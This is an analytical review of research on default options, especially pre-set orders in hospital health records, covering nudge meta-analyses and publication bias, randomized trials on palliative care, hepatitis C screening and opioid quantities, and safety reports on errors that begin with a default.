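An average of published studies will be too high if researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. They estimated that eight results were missing, but that including them would raise the average to 0.80. They advise caution because such tests are less reliable when results vary as much as these do.

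A wider dispute began in 2022, when Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects of "nudges" (changes to how a choice is presented) and reported an average effect size of 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data by averaging several statistical models of publication bias. The table shows how this changed the average for all nudges and for those that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults.

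| | Before correction | After correction | After correction, most precise result per study only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Changes to the structure of a choice | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

For structural changes, the corrected figure of 0.12 has an uncertainty range of 0 to 0.43, and the evidence is almost evenly balanced between an average effect and none. When only the most precise results are included, the evidence favours an effect by about three to one. The same analysis found evidence against any average effect for nudges that provide information or help people follow through on their intentions. The evidence for an effect is therefore stronger for the category that contains defaults than for the others, but its average effect may still be much smaller than the published studies suggest.

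The methods blog Data Colada objected to averaging such different interventions at all. In their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and colleagues agreed that the variation between studies is an important issue. They had already noted in their original analysis that some nudges might work even if the average effect is zero.

A more recent reanalysis, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), questions how the corrections reach an average near zero. The corrections assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If the curve is centred near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire, yet 91% of the published effects are positive. The models therefore imply that a large number of negative results went unpublished. But the published record would look much the same if hardly any results were missing and most nudges did very little while a few did a lot.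 The data alone can't show which is true. The analysis also estimates that about 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again in an exact repeat. It is a blog post that hasn't been peer reviewed, but its point about the bell curve doesn't depend on its new method.

Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) also support the sceptical side. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, they reach a similar conclusion to Maier and colleagues for environmental behaviour, the area where Jachimowicz and colleagues found defaults to be weakest.

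None of these corrections gives a separate estimate for defaults, so 0.68 is best treated as a generous figure. There is still little doubt that some defaults have large effects, because some individual experiments are convincing by themselves. The dispute is not directly about why people keep a default, but if journals preferred studies with striking results, the comparison between studies with strong and weak endorsement could be distorted too.

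### Whether expertise protects

Professionals know more about their choices than most of the people in these experiments. In *Are experienced people affected by a pre-set default option*, Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues (2011) tested 240 people flying to a conference of environmental economists in Gothenburg. The registration form asked whether they wanted to offset their flight's carbon emissions, at a price of €10 from within Europe or €40 from elsewhere. The researchers randomly varied which answer, if any, was already selected.

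When paying was the default, 43.2% of participants paid, compared with 39.3% when not paying was the default and 46.8% when there was no default and they had to choose. These differences could easily have arisen by chance. Löfgren and colleagues conclude that default effects weaken with experience.

The experiment is too small to establish this. If the three groups were about equal in size, the true difference between opt-out and opt-in could plausibly be anywhere from −11 to +19 points. That range excludes the meta-analysis's average of 27 points, but it includes effects large enough to matter to a hospital. The experiment also didn't give the same form to inexperienced people, so the weak effect may have come from the form's environmental subject rather than the economists' knowledge, since environmental defaults tend to have smaller effects on everyone.

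The economists may have resisted the default because they had already made up their minds. Altmann and colleagues compare this result with a study by Bronchetti and others, in which a savings default had essentially no effect on people who already had firm plans for the money. Those people did not need financial expertise to resist the default. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who always prescribes 10 tablets after a hernia repair would likely ignore a default of 20.

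Löfgren and colleagues describe a tennis experiment by Fleming and colleagues, which suggests that the difficulty of a decision also affects how often people keep the default. Participants judged whether a ball had landed in or out, with one answer set as the default. The closer the call, the more often they kept the default. A line call is more like a diagnosis than a choice of light bulb is, because it has a correct answer. Experts should find fewer cases difficult, so a default would influence fewer of their decisions, but this experiment gives no reason to expect them to resist it in the cases they still find difficult.

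Making the same choice repeatedly doesn't necessarily weaken a default either. In a field experiment at a large Swedish university, Egebark and Ekström changed the printers' default from one-sided to two-sided. They found that the default determined about a third of all printing, and daily paper use fell by 15%. The effect was just as strong six months later, although people who print regularly have many chances to notice and change the setting. Encouraging people to save paper had no effect, so the new default probably didn't work only by showing them what the university wanted.

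The economists and the printer users were not making professional judgements about someone else's case. An economist who offsets a flight spends her own money, and a badly chosen printer setting wastes a sheet of paper. A doctor has a duty to the patient and may have to explain the decision later, which could make her check a default more carefully or give her a reason to keep it.

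## Randomized trials of default orders in health records

Several research teams have randomized the defaults that clinicians see in working hospitals and clinics. In most of these trials, the hospital or the researchers chose one default for a whole group of patients, such as everyone over 65 with advanced kidney failure, without using a predictive model to assess each patient. Trust in a prediction about the patient therefore can't explain any change in orders under such defaults. Implied endorsement, effort, reference dependence and fear of blame remain possible explanations.

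### Palliative care by default

The largest of these trials concerned palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms and stress of serious illness and can be given alongside curative treatment. *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) enrolled 34,239 patients aged 65 or older with advanced chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, dementia or kidney failure at 11 US hospitals.

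Under usual care, doctors had to order consultations with palliative care specialists themselves, whereas under the default, the health record ordered them automatically. The PAIR Center's *Randomized Evaluation of Default Access to Palliative Services (REDAPS)*, a project page from the University of Pennsylvania group that ran the trial, explains that clinicians received an alert about the order and had up to 24 hours to cancel it. Patients and their families could also decline the consultation.

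The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital starts with usual care and switches to the default at a randomly chosen time. Because hospitals switch at different times, the researchers can compare hospitals with and without the default in the same month, as well as each hospital before and after its switch. The design suits a health system that eventually wants the default everywhere. Its weakness is that the default periods come later, on average, than the usual-care periods. If palliative care was becoming more popular anyway, the researchers have to estimate that trend and remove it.

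Courtright and colleagues based their main analysis on the 24,065 patients who stayed at least 72 hours. Of those with a default order, 43.9% had a consultation, compared with 16.6% under usual care. Their consultations came sooner, after an average of 3.4 days instead of 4.6. The increase of 27 percentage points happens to match the average that Jachimowicz and colleagues found for yes-or-no choices outside medicine.

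The default made no significant difference to length of stay, the trial's main outcome. Patients in both groups stayed about five days, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the same university. The median stay was an estimated 0.5% shorter with the default, with a margin of error from 3.5% shorter to 2.5% longer. Patients in the default group were more likely to leave hospital for hospice care and to have a do-not-resuscitate order at discharge. Their risk of dying in hospital was not significantly different.

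*A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care* (Raeke, 2024) also reports an estimated 9.6% reduction in median stay for patients who saw a specialist only because of the default. These patients can't be identified individually, so such estimates normally assume that the default could affect a stay only by leading to a consultation. Dividing the overall reduction of 0.5% among the extra 27 patients in every 100 who saw a specialist gives a reduction of only about 2%. Medians can't be divided exactly this way, but the gap suggests that the 9.6% figure depends heavily on the statistical model.

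### What an uncancelled order means

Raeke reports that clinicians cancelled fewer than 10% of the default orders. Fewer than half of the patients saw a specialist, so counting every uncancelled order as compliance would give a misleading rate of more than 90%. The cancellation and visit rates may not cover exactly the same patients, so the table is approximate.

| For every 100 patients with a default order | Number of patients |
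|---|---|
| The clinician cancelled the order | Fewer than 10 |
| The order stood | More than 90 |
| The patient had a consultation | About 44 |
| The patient would have had one under usual care | About 17 |

More than 46 in every 100 patients therefore never had a consultation even though nobody cancelled the order. The trial allowed hospitals to hire more palliative care staff but did not require it, and Raeke suggests that limited staffing may explain part of the gap. Some patients may also have refused the consultation or gone home before it could happen. The default added about 27 consultations per 100 patients, less than a third of the number of uncancelled orders.

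The cancellation rate is also a poor measure of doctors' opinions. Under usual care, about 83 of every 100 patients had no consultation. If doing nothing revealed an opinion, doctors at these hospitals would have opposed consultations for most patients under usual care and favoured them for nearly all patients under the default order.

Courtright told Raeke that the results suggest clinicians generally found the default acceptable. That may be true, but doctors would also have left the order in place if they never read the alert, or if they saw little reason to cancel because they expected the palliative care team to be too busy to come.

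Interviews with 28 hospitalists, doctors who specialise in hospital care, suggest some reasons why doctors agreed. The interviews were about patients with advanced dementia, the group for whom clinicians cancelled least often. According to the PAIR Center, the hospitalists were more likely to want a consultation when the disease was very advanced, the patient was receiving aggressive treatment, or the family and the clinical team disagreed about goals. Limited time was another strong reason, and some hospitalists lacked confidence in their own palliative care skills.

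Some of these doctors therefore had good reasons to want the consultation. They hoped a specialist would take on a long and difficult conversation with a family, which would save them far more time than the few seconds it takes to cancel an order. Models of effort usually include the effort of changing the default, but accepting this one also relieved doctors of a task. It isn't clear from the interviews how many orders were left in place for this reason.

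### A default compared with an alert

The palliative care trial compared a default and an alert with usual care, which had neither, so some of the increase may have come from reminding doctors that palliative care was available. Reminders can have large effects without any default. *Effect of a Default Order vs an Alert* (Mehta, Torgersen and colleagues, 2022) cites a trial by Yartel and others in which an alert accompanied a rise in hepatitis C screening from 3.6% to 30.9% of primary care patients.

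Mehta and colleagues ran a trial that comes much closer to isolating the effect of the default. Pennsylvania requires hospitals to offer hepatitis C screening to certain patients, and two teaching hospitals in the University of Pennsylvania's health system were already using an alert for those born between 1945 and 1965. The alert interrupted the clinician, who could choose "order" or "do not order" and give a reason for declining. The researchers replaced it with a line in the order set that clinicians use when admitting a patient. The test was already ticked, and clinicians had to give a reason for unticking it.

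One hospital switched in September 2020 and the other in January 2021, with the order chosen at random. Between those dates, the researchers updated the alert at the second hospital to include the same explanation as the new default: the patient met the criteria, state law required the hospital to offer the test, and a specialist team would follow up positive results. The table shows the percentage of eligible patients for whom clinicians ordered the test.

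| | June to September 2020 | September 2020 to January 2021 | January to April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 41.5% (alert) | 47.5% (reworded alert) | 84.5% (default) |
| Hospital B | 34.5% (alert) | 76.9% (default) | 78.5% (default) |

Orders at hospital B rose by 42 points when it switched, while hospital A's rose by 6. When hospital A switched, its orders rose by 37 points and hospital B's by less than 2. The new wording can explain at most a small part of the change, because hospital A had that wording for almost four months before its orders jumped.

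This is strong evidence that the arrangement of the screen can matter a great deal when the stated advice stays the same, but it doesn't show which feature mattered. Mehta and colleagues point to the change from opt-in to opt-out, fewer clicks, and the test's placement in an order set that clinicians had to complete anyway. Clinicians may also read a ticked box as a stronger endorsement than an alert with the same wording.

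Postponing the decision left the test unordered under the alert but in place for the next morning's blood draw under the default. The alert offered "defer until I speak with patient" as a reason for not ordering, and a busy doctor who chose it might never return to the question. Some of the difference may therefore come from doctors who had no objection to the test but never got round to ordering it.

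The trial had only two hospitals, so random assignment determined only which one changed its screen first. The adjusted effect was 38 points, and the published margin of error, 36 to 40, is probably too narrow because it reflects variation between patients but not between hospitals. But an unrelated cause could explain the effect only if it began at each hospital just as that hospital's screen changed.

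The default had a smaller effect on the number of infections found. Tests found active virus in 1.1% of patients under the default and 0.7% under the alert, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Most of the additional tests were negative, as expected when few of the people screened have the infection.

### Changing a habit

A default can also reduce unnecessary care. When radiotherapy aims to cure a cancer, clinicians often scan the patient every day to position the beam accurately. Under clinical guidelines, daily scans are considered unnecessary when the treatment is palliative, and each one prolongs the session for a patient who may be in pain. The researchers attributed the unnecessary scans to habit, according to a Penn Medicine press release.

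According to The Hospitalist, Sharma and colleagues (2019) ran a two-year stepped-wedge trial of a default order that specified no daily imaging during palliative treatment. The 21 radiation oncologists in the trial could select another frequency. The university practice received the default first, followed by four community practices, and the trial covered 1,188 courses of treatment.

The share of courses with daily imaging fell from 68.2% before the default to 32.4% afterwards, a drop of about 36 percentage points. Adjusting for other differences reduced the estimate to about 19 points. The rest of the drop may reflect a change in practice that was already under way or differences between the patients treated at different times. The adjusted reduction is still large for a change that left doctors with all their options.

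The researchers counted imaging as daily when the patient had a scan at 80% or more of treatments. This measures the scans patients received, so it avoids the problem with counting uncancelled orders. The trial can't show why the doctors complied. They may have found the default easier, but it also matched national guidelines, so a doctor who ordered daily scans out of habit could have noticed the new setting and recognised that it was right. A default of daily imaging for the same patients would have helped to separate these explanations, but it would have encouraged care that guidelines advise against.

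### How much a default quantity matters

Opioid prescriptions allow a finer measurement, because researchers can change the default quantity by a few tablets and see how much of the change reaches the patient. Montoy, Coralic and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns*, did this in two California emergency departments. Every four weeks, they randomly set the pre-filled quantity for each of three common opioid medicines to 5, 10 or 15 tablets, or left the box empty, as in Memphis.

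The researchers did not tell staff about the changes or the study, so new advice accompanying each number can't explain the results.

Across 4,320 prescriptions by 104 professionals, each extra tablet in the default was associated with 0.19 more tablets prescribed. Raising the default from 5 to 15 would add about 1.9 tablets to the average prescription. The increase per extra default tablet would be 1 if every prescriber kept the default and 0 if every prescriber ignored it. An increase of 0.19 could arise if about one prescription in five followed the default exactly and the rest were unaffected, but a smaller effect on many more prescriptions could produce the same average.

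In the hepatitis trial, ticking the box in advance changed the order for about 38 patients in every 100, which is 0.38 of the largest possible change on the same scale. The opioid default had a smaller effect, but the difference is less extreme than comparing "two tablets" with "38 percentage points" suggests.

The estimate of 0.19 may be too high. HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020) reports that it fell to 0.08 in an analysis that adjusted for other factors, which would make the difference between defaults of 5 and 15 only 0.8 tablets. One possible reason is that the data behind the 0.19 include prescriptions written before and after the randomized period. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the usual default was 12 tablets in one department and 20 in the other, so comparing those two defaults partly means comparing two hospitals.

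Healio's *Default EMR settings improve opioid prescribing practices* (2020) gives the results for each setting, compared with a default of 20.

| Default quantity | Average number of tablets prescribed, compared with a default of 20 |
|---|---|
| 15 | 1.1 fewer |
| 12 | 2.5 fewer |
| 10 | 1.2 fewer |
| 5 | 2.9 fewer |
| Blank | 2.0 fewer |

Prescriptions were 1.8 tablets larger with a default of 15 than with a default of 5, close to the predicted 1.9. But the difference between 5 and 10 was also 1.8, so raising the default from 10 to 15 made almost no difference. Prescriptions were smaller with a default of 12 than with a default of 10. The default alone is unlikely to explain this, but it would make sense if the department that normally used 12 also tended to prescribe less.

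### What the blank box says about anchoring

The blank box gives a rough idea of what doctors prescribe when they see no number. Subtracting the differences in the table suggests that doctors with a blank box prescribed 0.9 tablets more than with a default of 5, 0.8 fewer than with a default of 10, and 0.9 fewer than with a default of 15. The margins of error are probably about one tablet either way.

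Anchoring could explain why the low default reduced prescriptions and the higher ones increased them, but it doesn't fit the result for 10. Prescriptions averaged 14.8 tablets before the trial, so doctors with a blank box probably still averaged more than 10. An anchor of 10 should have lowered that average, but prescriptions were slightly larger, though the difference is small enough to be chance. The effort explanation has much the same problem, because doctors who wanted 12 or 15 tablets might have settled for 10, which would also have lowered the average.

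When the box was blank, doctors who had seen 12 or 20 on every prescription may still have typed the familiar number from memory. Leaving the box blank also removes the anchor, the saved effort and any implied endorsement at once, so the two-tablet difference from the default of 20 can't be attributed to anchoring alone.

Prescriptions in which doctors change the default are better evidence for telling anchoring from effort, since anchoring should make quantities close to the default more common and effort should make them rarer. *Association between Electronic Medical Record Implementation of Default Opioid Prescription Quantities*, an uncontrolled study of two other emergency departments, fits the effort explanation better. When a default of 10 tablets replaced manual entry, prescriptions for exactly 10 rose from 20.6% to 43.3%, while those for 11 to 19 fell from 33.5% to 20.1%.

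### A longer trial in the Bronx

Bachhuber and colleagues tested a single default over a longer period and in more places. They randomized 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments in the Bronx, New York, to either a default of 10 tablets for new opioid prescriptions or their existing settings, which were usually 30 tablets or blank. They randomized whole sites so that each prescriber would mostly see one version of the screen. The analysis covered 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients, from six months before the change to 18 months after it.

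At the sites with the new default, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1%, or nearly 16 points. The share also rose at the control sites, from 28.4% to 36.0%. After adjusting for differences between sites, prescribers and patients, the researchers estimated that the default itself raised the share by 7.6 points, about half the increase they would have found without a control group.

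The effect on the average number of tablets is less certain. Bachhuber and colleagues estimate that the default reduced it by 2.1, but the unadjusted average fell more at the control sites (from 45.1 to 34.7, or 23%) than at the sites with the default (from 32.2 to 25.3, or 21%). Unlike the rise in small prescriptions, the estimated reduction therefore depends on the statistical adjustment. A minority of very large prescriptions also pulled the averages far above the medians, which never exceeded 15 tablets.

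Doctors kept responding to the new default. Its effect on the share of small prescriptions was two percentage points larger in the following year than in the first six months. The Swedish printers' setting also kept its effect over time.

The researchers also found similar results whether the default of 10 replaced a larger number or filled an empty box. If the new default had worked only by removing larger defaults that inflated prescriptions, the effect should have been concentrated among products that previously had those larger defaults. The comparison suggests that the 10 itself had some influence, but it was exploratory, and only eight of the 44 products had previously had a blank box.

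### Asking doctors to choose

If lack of attention were the only reason doctors failed to order recommended care, active choice should work about as well as a default.

Patel and colleagues (2018) tested active choice with 96 primary care physicians at 32 clinics in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. According to Wang and Groene, the trial had three groups. Physicians in the first group received an email linking to a list of patients eligible for a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. They had to choose whether to prescribe it for each patient and justify the choice. The second group received the same list and a comparison of their prescribing with that of their peers. The third group continued as usual.

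Compared with usual care, active choice alone raised the share of eligible patients with a prescription by 4.1 percentage points (confidence interval −0.8 to 13.1), and active choice with peer comparison raised it by 5.8 points (0.9 to 13.5). Only the second increase is statistically significant, so active choice alone may have had no effect. The two estimates are too close to show that adding the peer comparison made a difference.

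This is weak evidence that active choice works, but it doesn't show that active choice fails, because the result is also consistent with an increase of 13 points, which would be worth having. Physicians received the list by email, outside the visit, with two reminders over two months, which may have limited the effect of the choice. If a physician never opened the list, her patients presumably went without a statin, so the default was still no prescription unless she engaged with it.

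Prompts within the health record appear to have done better. Wang and Groene report increases of about 12 points in orders for colonoscopies and mammograms after one practice introduced the "accept" or "cancel" prompt, compared with similar practices nearby. Orders for flu vaccines rose by 6.6 points in a similar study. But neither study was randomized, so other differences between the practices may have contributed.

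In a randomized trial by Persell and colleagues (2016), which Wang and Groene also review, an alert that asked doctors to justify antibiotic prescriptions had no detectable effect (odds ratio 0.98, where 1 means no effect). The trial had only 28 clinicians, and the margin of error ran from 0.42 to 2.29, so the alert could have more than halved the odds or more than doubled them. The trial was too small to show whether a design that relies on effort and accountability instead of a default works.

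The hepatitis trial is the most informative comparison of a prompt with a default, because the prompt was already in the record and required an answer. Even with the prompt, clinicians ordered no test for more than half of the patients. Drawing attention to the choice was therefore not enough to match the default, at least for a routine blood test that the clinician could defer.

### When defaults fail

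Published studies may understate how often changing a default fails. Raban and colleagues reviewed nine hospital interventions that changed a default, and every one reported an improvement. Several of the studies were at serious risk of bias, and hospitals have little reason to publish a default change that had no effect. The randomized trials are better evidence of where defaults have less effect.

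Default orders are limited by whether staff can carry them out. In the hepatitis trial, about 87% of the tests ordered under the default took place, because staff could add them to the next morning's blood draw. A palliative care consultation needs a specialist with time to visit. In a more recent trial, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, used default orders for outpatients identified by an algorithm. Again, only 44% had a consultation, though this was far more than the 8% under usual care. A hospital that wants more consultations may gain more from hiring another specialist than from making its default harder to cancel.

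When the California defaults changed, the quantities doctors prescribed changed by less than half as much, perhaps because many doctors already had a number in mind. The doctors were not asked what they would otherwise have prescribed, so the trial can't show whether the prescriptions that changed were the ones they felt least sure about.

A default can also change orders as intended and still be wrong for some patients. In the Bronx, the 10-tablet default did not significantly increase repeat prescriptions or emergency visits overall, but the results were worse for patients given schedule II opioids, a legal category that includes stronger drugs such as oxycodone. The default's effect on the share of patients needing another opioid prescription within 30 days was 4.8 percentage points higher in this group than among patients given weaker opioids. Its effect on the share visiting an emergency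 department was 1.7 points higher.

Bachhuber and colleagues did not expect the rise in emergency visits and suggest that some patients may have returned because their pain was undertreated. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers had no direct record of pain. If the explanation is right, some doctors kept the default of 10 for patients who needed more, even though they could have typed another number. The researchers recommend testing separate defaults for stronger and weaker opioids, which would leave doctors with fewer prescriptions to correct.

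## Before-and-after studies and safety reports on pre-set orders

Randomized trials of hospital software are rare. Raban and colleagues found 18 studies of nudges built into hospital records, and the only randomized trial among them evaluated displaying the prices of laboratory tests. Hospitals usually change a default for everyone on the same day, so researchers can only compare results before and after, as in Memphis, where other changes may explain part of the result. One hospital later changed its default back, which makes its results much harder to attribute to other changes.

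### A default switched on and off

After a transfusion of platelets, the blood cells that form clots, a doctor can order a platelet count to see whether the transfusion worked. At Penn State's Hershey Medical Center, the transfusion order set listed this test with an empty box. In 2012 the hospital began ticking the box in advance, then went back to leaving it empty about three months later. Olson, Hollenbeak and colleagues counted how many transfusion orders included the test in each period in *Default settings of computerized physician order entry system order sets* (2015).

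| Box for the platelet count | Transfusion orders | Orders that included the test |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1,312 | 7.0% |
| Ticked in advance | 1,256 | 59.4% |
| Empty again | 717 | 7.5% |

The hospital's recommendations about the test stayed the same throughout, and there were no consensus guidelines on whether patients needed it.

A rise from 7% to 59% after a single change might reflect a new group of residents or a campaign for closer monitoring. To explain the fall as well, that other cause would have had to disappear just as the hospital unticked the box. Slow trends are even less likely to explain both changes, because they seldom reverse just when a default changes. A similar test after red cell transfusions rose from 8.3% to 57.5% of orders when the hospital ticked its box, but the hospital left that box ticked.

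The hospital made the reversal because clinicians had complained that the extra tests meant drawing too much blood through central lines, tubes that run into a large vein, and could lead to infections, especially in cancer patients. Their worry may have contributed to the fall in testing, but it can't account for the earlier rise, which prompted the worry.

The return to 7.5% also shows that the doctors learned little from the default. If three months of extra results had convinced them that the test was useful, some would have kept ordering it. Allowing for chance, at most about 3 of the 52 percentage points gained could have persisted. The doctors don't seem to have formed a habit either, perhaps because the box was already ticked and they never practised ticking it themselves.

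Implied endorsement could still explain the result. A resident might have taken the ticked box as the hospital's advice to run the test, and later taken the empty box as advice that the patient didn't need it. Her belief would have changed with the default. The reversal is therefore evidence against lasting persuasion, but it doesn't show whether the default worked through implied endorsement, effort or inattention.

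Olson and colleagues conclude that doctors follow order sets with little thought about the patient. That seems too strong, because doctors had to notice the ticked test to remove it, and they removed it from 41% of orders. Residents and other trainees placed most of the orders, and the researchers suggest that doctors with more settled habits might question a default more often.

The study may also overstate the effect on patients. It included a count only if the doctor ordered it from the same order set within five minutes of ordering the transfusion. A doctor who left the box empty could still order a count later, so more than 7% of patients may have had one.

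### Removing an option and removing a default

The intensive care unit at Bristol Royal Infirmary in England had a prescribing template that listed several intravenous fluids for staff to give when a clinician asked. In April 2009 the unit took starch solution off the list. Doctors could still prescribe it from elsewhere in the system, but the average amount per patient fell from 480 ml to 21 ml a month, according to *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool* (Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues, 2013).

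Both before and after the change, patients received starch only if a clinician chose it over the other fluids, although Herbert and colleagues call it a default option. The change made starch harder to find. Doctors also no longer saw it beside the alternatives, so they may not have thought of it, and some may have read its removal as disapproval. Raban and colleagues therefore classify the change as one of effort.

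The Bristol doctors already intended to use less starch but were still giving it regularly, which suggests that they kept using it because it was convenient. Given their intention, use might have fallen somewhat anyway, and the abstract reports no comparison with another unit.

The same unit introduced a true default when it added an antiseptic mouthwash to its admission order set as an automatic order. Raban and colleagues report that prescriptions rose from 55.3% to 90.4%, and that the effects of both changes lasted for years. Requiring extra effort doesn't always have a lasting effect, though. Another hospital stopped doctors from setting up recurring daily blood tests, so they had to order each day's tests by hand. Testing fell by 8.5% but returned to its old level within a year, perhaps because doctors who wanted the tests badly enough got used to the extra clicks.

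A hospital can also remove a default without changing the available options. An academic emergency department with 58,000 visits a year deleted a default of 20 tablets from its opioid prescriptions, as the Memphis hospital did. In *By Default*, Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues compared the 12 months before the change with the 10 months after. The share of prescriptions for exactly 20 tablets fell from 50% to 23%, and the median fell from 20 tablets to 15.

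Quantities varied more, mainly because fewer prescriptions were for exactly 20 tablets. The middle half of prescriptions still ranged from 10 to 20 tablets, and 20 was still the most common choice. Doctors who had all been giving 20 evidently either had other amounts in mind already or arrived at them once they had to choose. Santistevan and colleagues suggest that doctors may have matched quantities better to patients' needs, giving fewer tablets for minor injuries and more for serious ones. This is plausible, but quantities would also vary more if doctors simply preferred different numbers, whatever the injury.

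### Silent and announced changes

Santistevan and colleagues report that the department deliberately sent staff no message about the change, to avoid influencing what they prescribed. An announcement adds an explicit endorsement to any that the default implies, so a study of an announced change measures their combined effect.

*Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Chua, Thorne and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-controlled of the silent changes. It covers 237 patients aged 12 to 25 who had their tonsils removed at the University of Michigan. The paediatric surgical service cut the default in its discharge order set from 30 opioid doses to 12. Its chief emailed the doctors that the order set was changing but didn't say how. The general surgical service, which kept its old settings, was the control group, though its patients were mostly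 adults.

The share of paediatric patients who received exactly 12 doses rose from 1.4% before the change to 44.3% afterwards. No control patient received 12 doses in the later period. The average paediatric prescription fell from 22.3 doses to 16.1, a reduction of 29% after allowing for the smaller fall in the control group.

The order set seems to have produced the change directly. After the change, 27 of the 52 paediatric patients whose doctors used the order set received 12 doses, while none of the nine whose doctors prescribed another way did. If word of a new standard had spread among the doctors, some of those nine would probably have received 12 doses too, although nine is a small number.

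The default therefore had a large effect without an explicit endorsement, but doctors may still have inferred one. Surgeons interviewed for *Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* said that defaults signal what is expected. A stated standard also had limited influence of its own, since doctors had been prescribing about 22 doses on average when the service's official standard and default were both 30. Chua and colleagues think that announcing 12 as the new standard might have reduced prescribing further.

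*Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed*, by Johnson, Lu and colleagues, describes a change at an emergency department in San Francisco. The department told staff in two emails and at two meetings that the default quantity for six opioids would fall from 20 tablets to 12.

| | Did staff know the new number in advance? | Change in default | Change in average prescription |
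|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, after tonsil surgery | No | 30 to 12 doses | 22.3 to 16.1 doses |
| San Francisco, emergency department | Yes | 20 to 12 tablets | 14.0 to 12.0 tablets |

The announced change had the smaller effect, but the announcement may not be the reason, because Michigan cut its default by more and started from larger prescriptions. A fair test would be to make the same change in every department and randomly choose which ones to tell.

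The San Francisco study weakens one argument for keeping new defaults secret. Some researchers had done so because they feared that clinicians who knew about the defaults would deliberately override them. In San Francisco the default was announced, and prescriptions still fell among physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Johnson and colleagues can't say whether the default or the announcement was responsible, or how many clinicians noticed the announcement, which was made at meetings of only 10 to 12 people.

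### How the published record can mislead

Raban and colleagues reviewed eight studies of nine default changes, and all nine changes were reported as improvements. They judged three studies to be at serious risk of bias and three at moderate risk, and the other two reported too little to judge. The effects lasted in all three studies that followed a default for a year or more.

In the review, "improvement" means only that care moved in the direction the researchers wanted. The platelet default counts as an improvement, although the hospital withdrew it over fears of infection. The switch from manual entry to a default of 10 tablets at two emergency departments also counts, although the average number of tablets stayed the same.

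Trends over time can make such results look better than they are. Hospitals tend to change a default when staff are already worried about a practice, and that worry may change the practice even if the default stays the same. In the department that deleted its 20-tablet default, opioid prescriptions also fell from 152 to 107 for every 1,000 patients sent home. Removing a default quantity gives doctors little reason to withhold opioids altogether, so they were probably becoming more cautious for some other reason, which could have reduced the quantities too. In the Bronx trial, which had a control group, about half the apparent effect of the default would have occurred without it.

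Selective publication would add to the problem. Suppose a new default reduces an unwanted practice by 5 percentage points in every hospital, while unrelated trends reduce it by another 10 points in half the hospitals and increase it by 10 points in the rest. The practice then falls by 15 points in the first group and rises by 5 in the second. If only the first group publishes, every published study will report a 15-point fall, three times the default's true effect.

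Nobody knows how many unsuccessful default changes have gone unreported. The review does include other kinds of interventions that failed, such as two of the four that displayed prices and both that relied on reminders. Journals therefore published some null results, which makes it less likely that selective reporting alone explains why every default change in the review succeeded.

*Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids* (Guilcher, Cimino and colleagues, 2023) summarises a study in which a default opioid order also failed to change prescribing at one of two organisations. At Weill Cornell Medicine, the share of prescriptions within the guideline limit of 12 pills rose from 12% to 31%. At the Institute for Family Health, it stayed at 44%, although it had room to rise. The keystrokes needed to place orders fell by 63% in the study, so a default can save doctors work without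 necessarily changing what they prescribe.

These biases matter most for small effects, such as the two-tablet fall in San Francisco. They are a poor explanation for the platelet result, where ordering rose by 52 points and then fell by the same amount.

### Errors that begin with a default

Studies of defaults usually measure averages, which can improve even when a few patients are harmed. Safety reports describe some of these cases. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013) analysed 324 reports of errors and hazards involving default values in health records. According to I Advance Senior Care's *EHR default values could lead to medication errors*, the analysts started with 1,249 reports from 2004 to 2013, picked out the 487 that contained the word "default" and confirmed that 324 were relevant.

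Of these, 200 involved treatment or tests at the wrong time, 71 involved the wrong dose and 28 involved orders that stopped automatically when they should have continued. Almost all the errors, 314, did no harm, and six reports described unsafe conditions. The other four patients suffered temporary harm:

- One received too much muscle relaxant because someone accepted a default dose that was higher than intended.
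- One received an extra dose of morphine because the default time came too soon after the last dose.
- One developed a fever after an antibiotic order reached its default stop time.
- One had rising sodium levels because a default note assigned a drug to respiratory therapy, so the nurses didn't give it.

These numbers can't show how often defaults cause errors. The analysts didn't know how many orders used defaults, or how many errors defaults had prevented. They would also have missed any report that didn't use the word "default", perhaps because its writer didn't realise the value had come from the software.

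Wrong data most often occurred because users failed to change the default. In other cases, the software overwrote what the user had typed. The hospital's records would then show that the user had accepted the default when they had overridden it. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority therefore advises hospitals to consider whether users can easily tell their own entries from the system's.

Most harm of this kind comes from applying one setting to patients who differ. The antibiotic stop that led to a fever had the same design as one that reduced antibiotic use by 25% at another hospital. Stopping after a fixed time suits patients who have recovered, but it also ends treatment for those who haven't unless somebody renews the order. The more often doctors see the default suit their patients, the less reason they have to check it. *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical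 decision support*, an interview study with hospital pharmacists and physicians, suggests that doctors accept the usual regimen by association, without checking whether it fits the patient. Pharmacists then have to catch the mistakes, which adds to the work of both professions.

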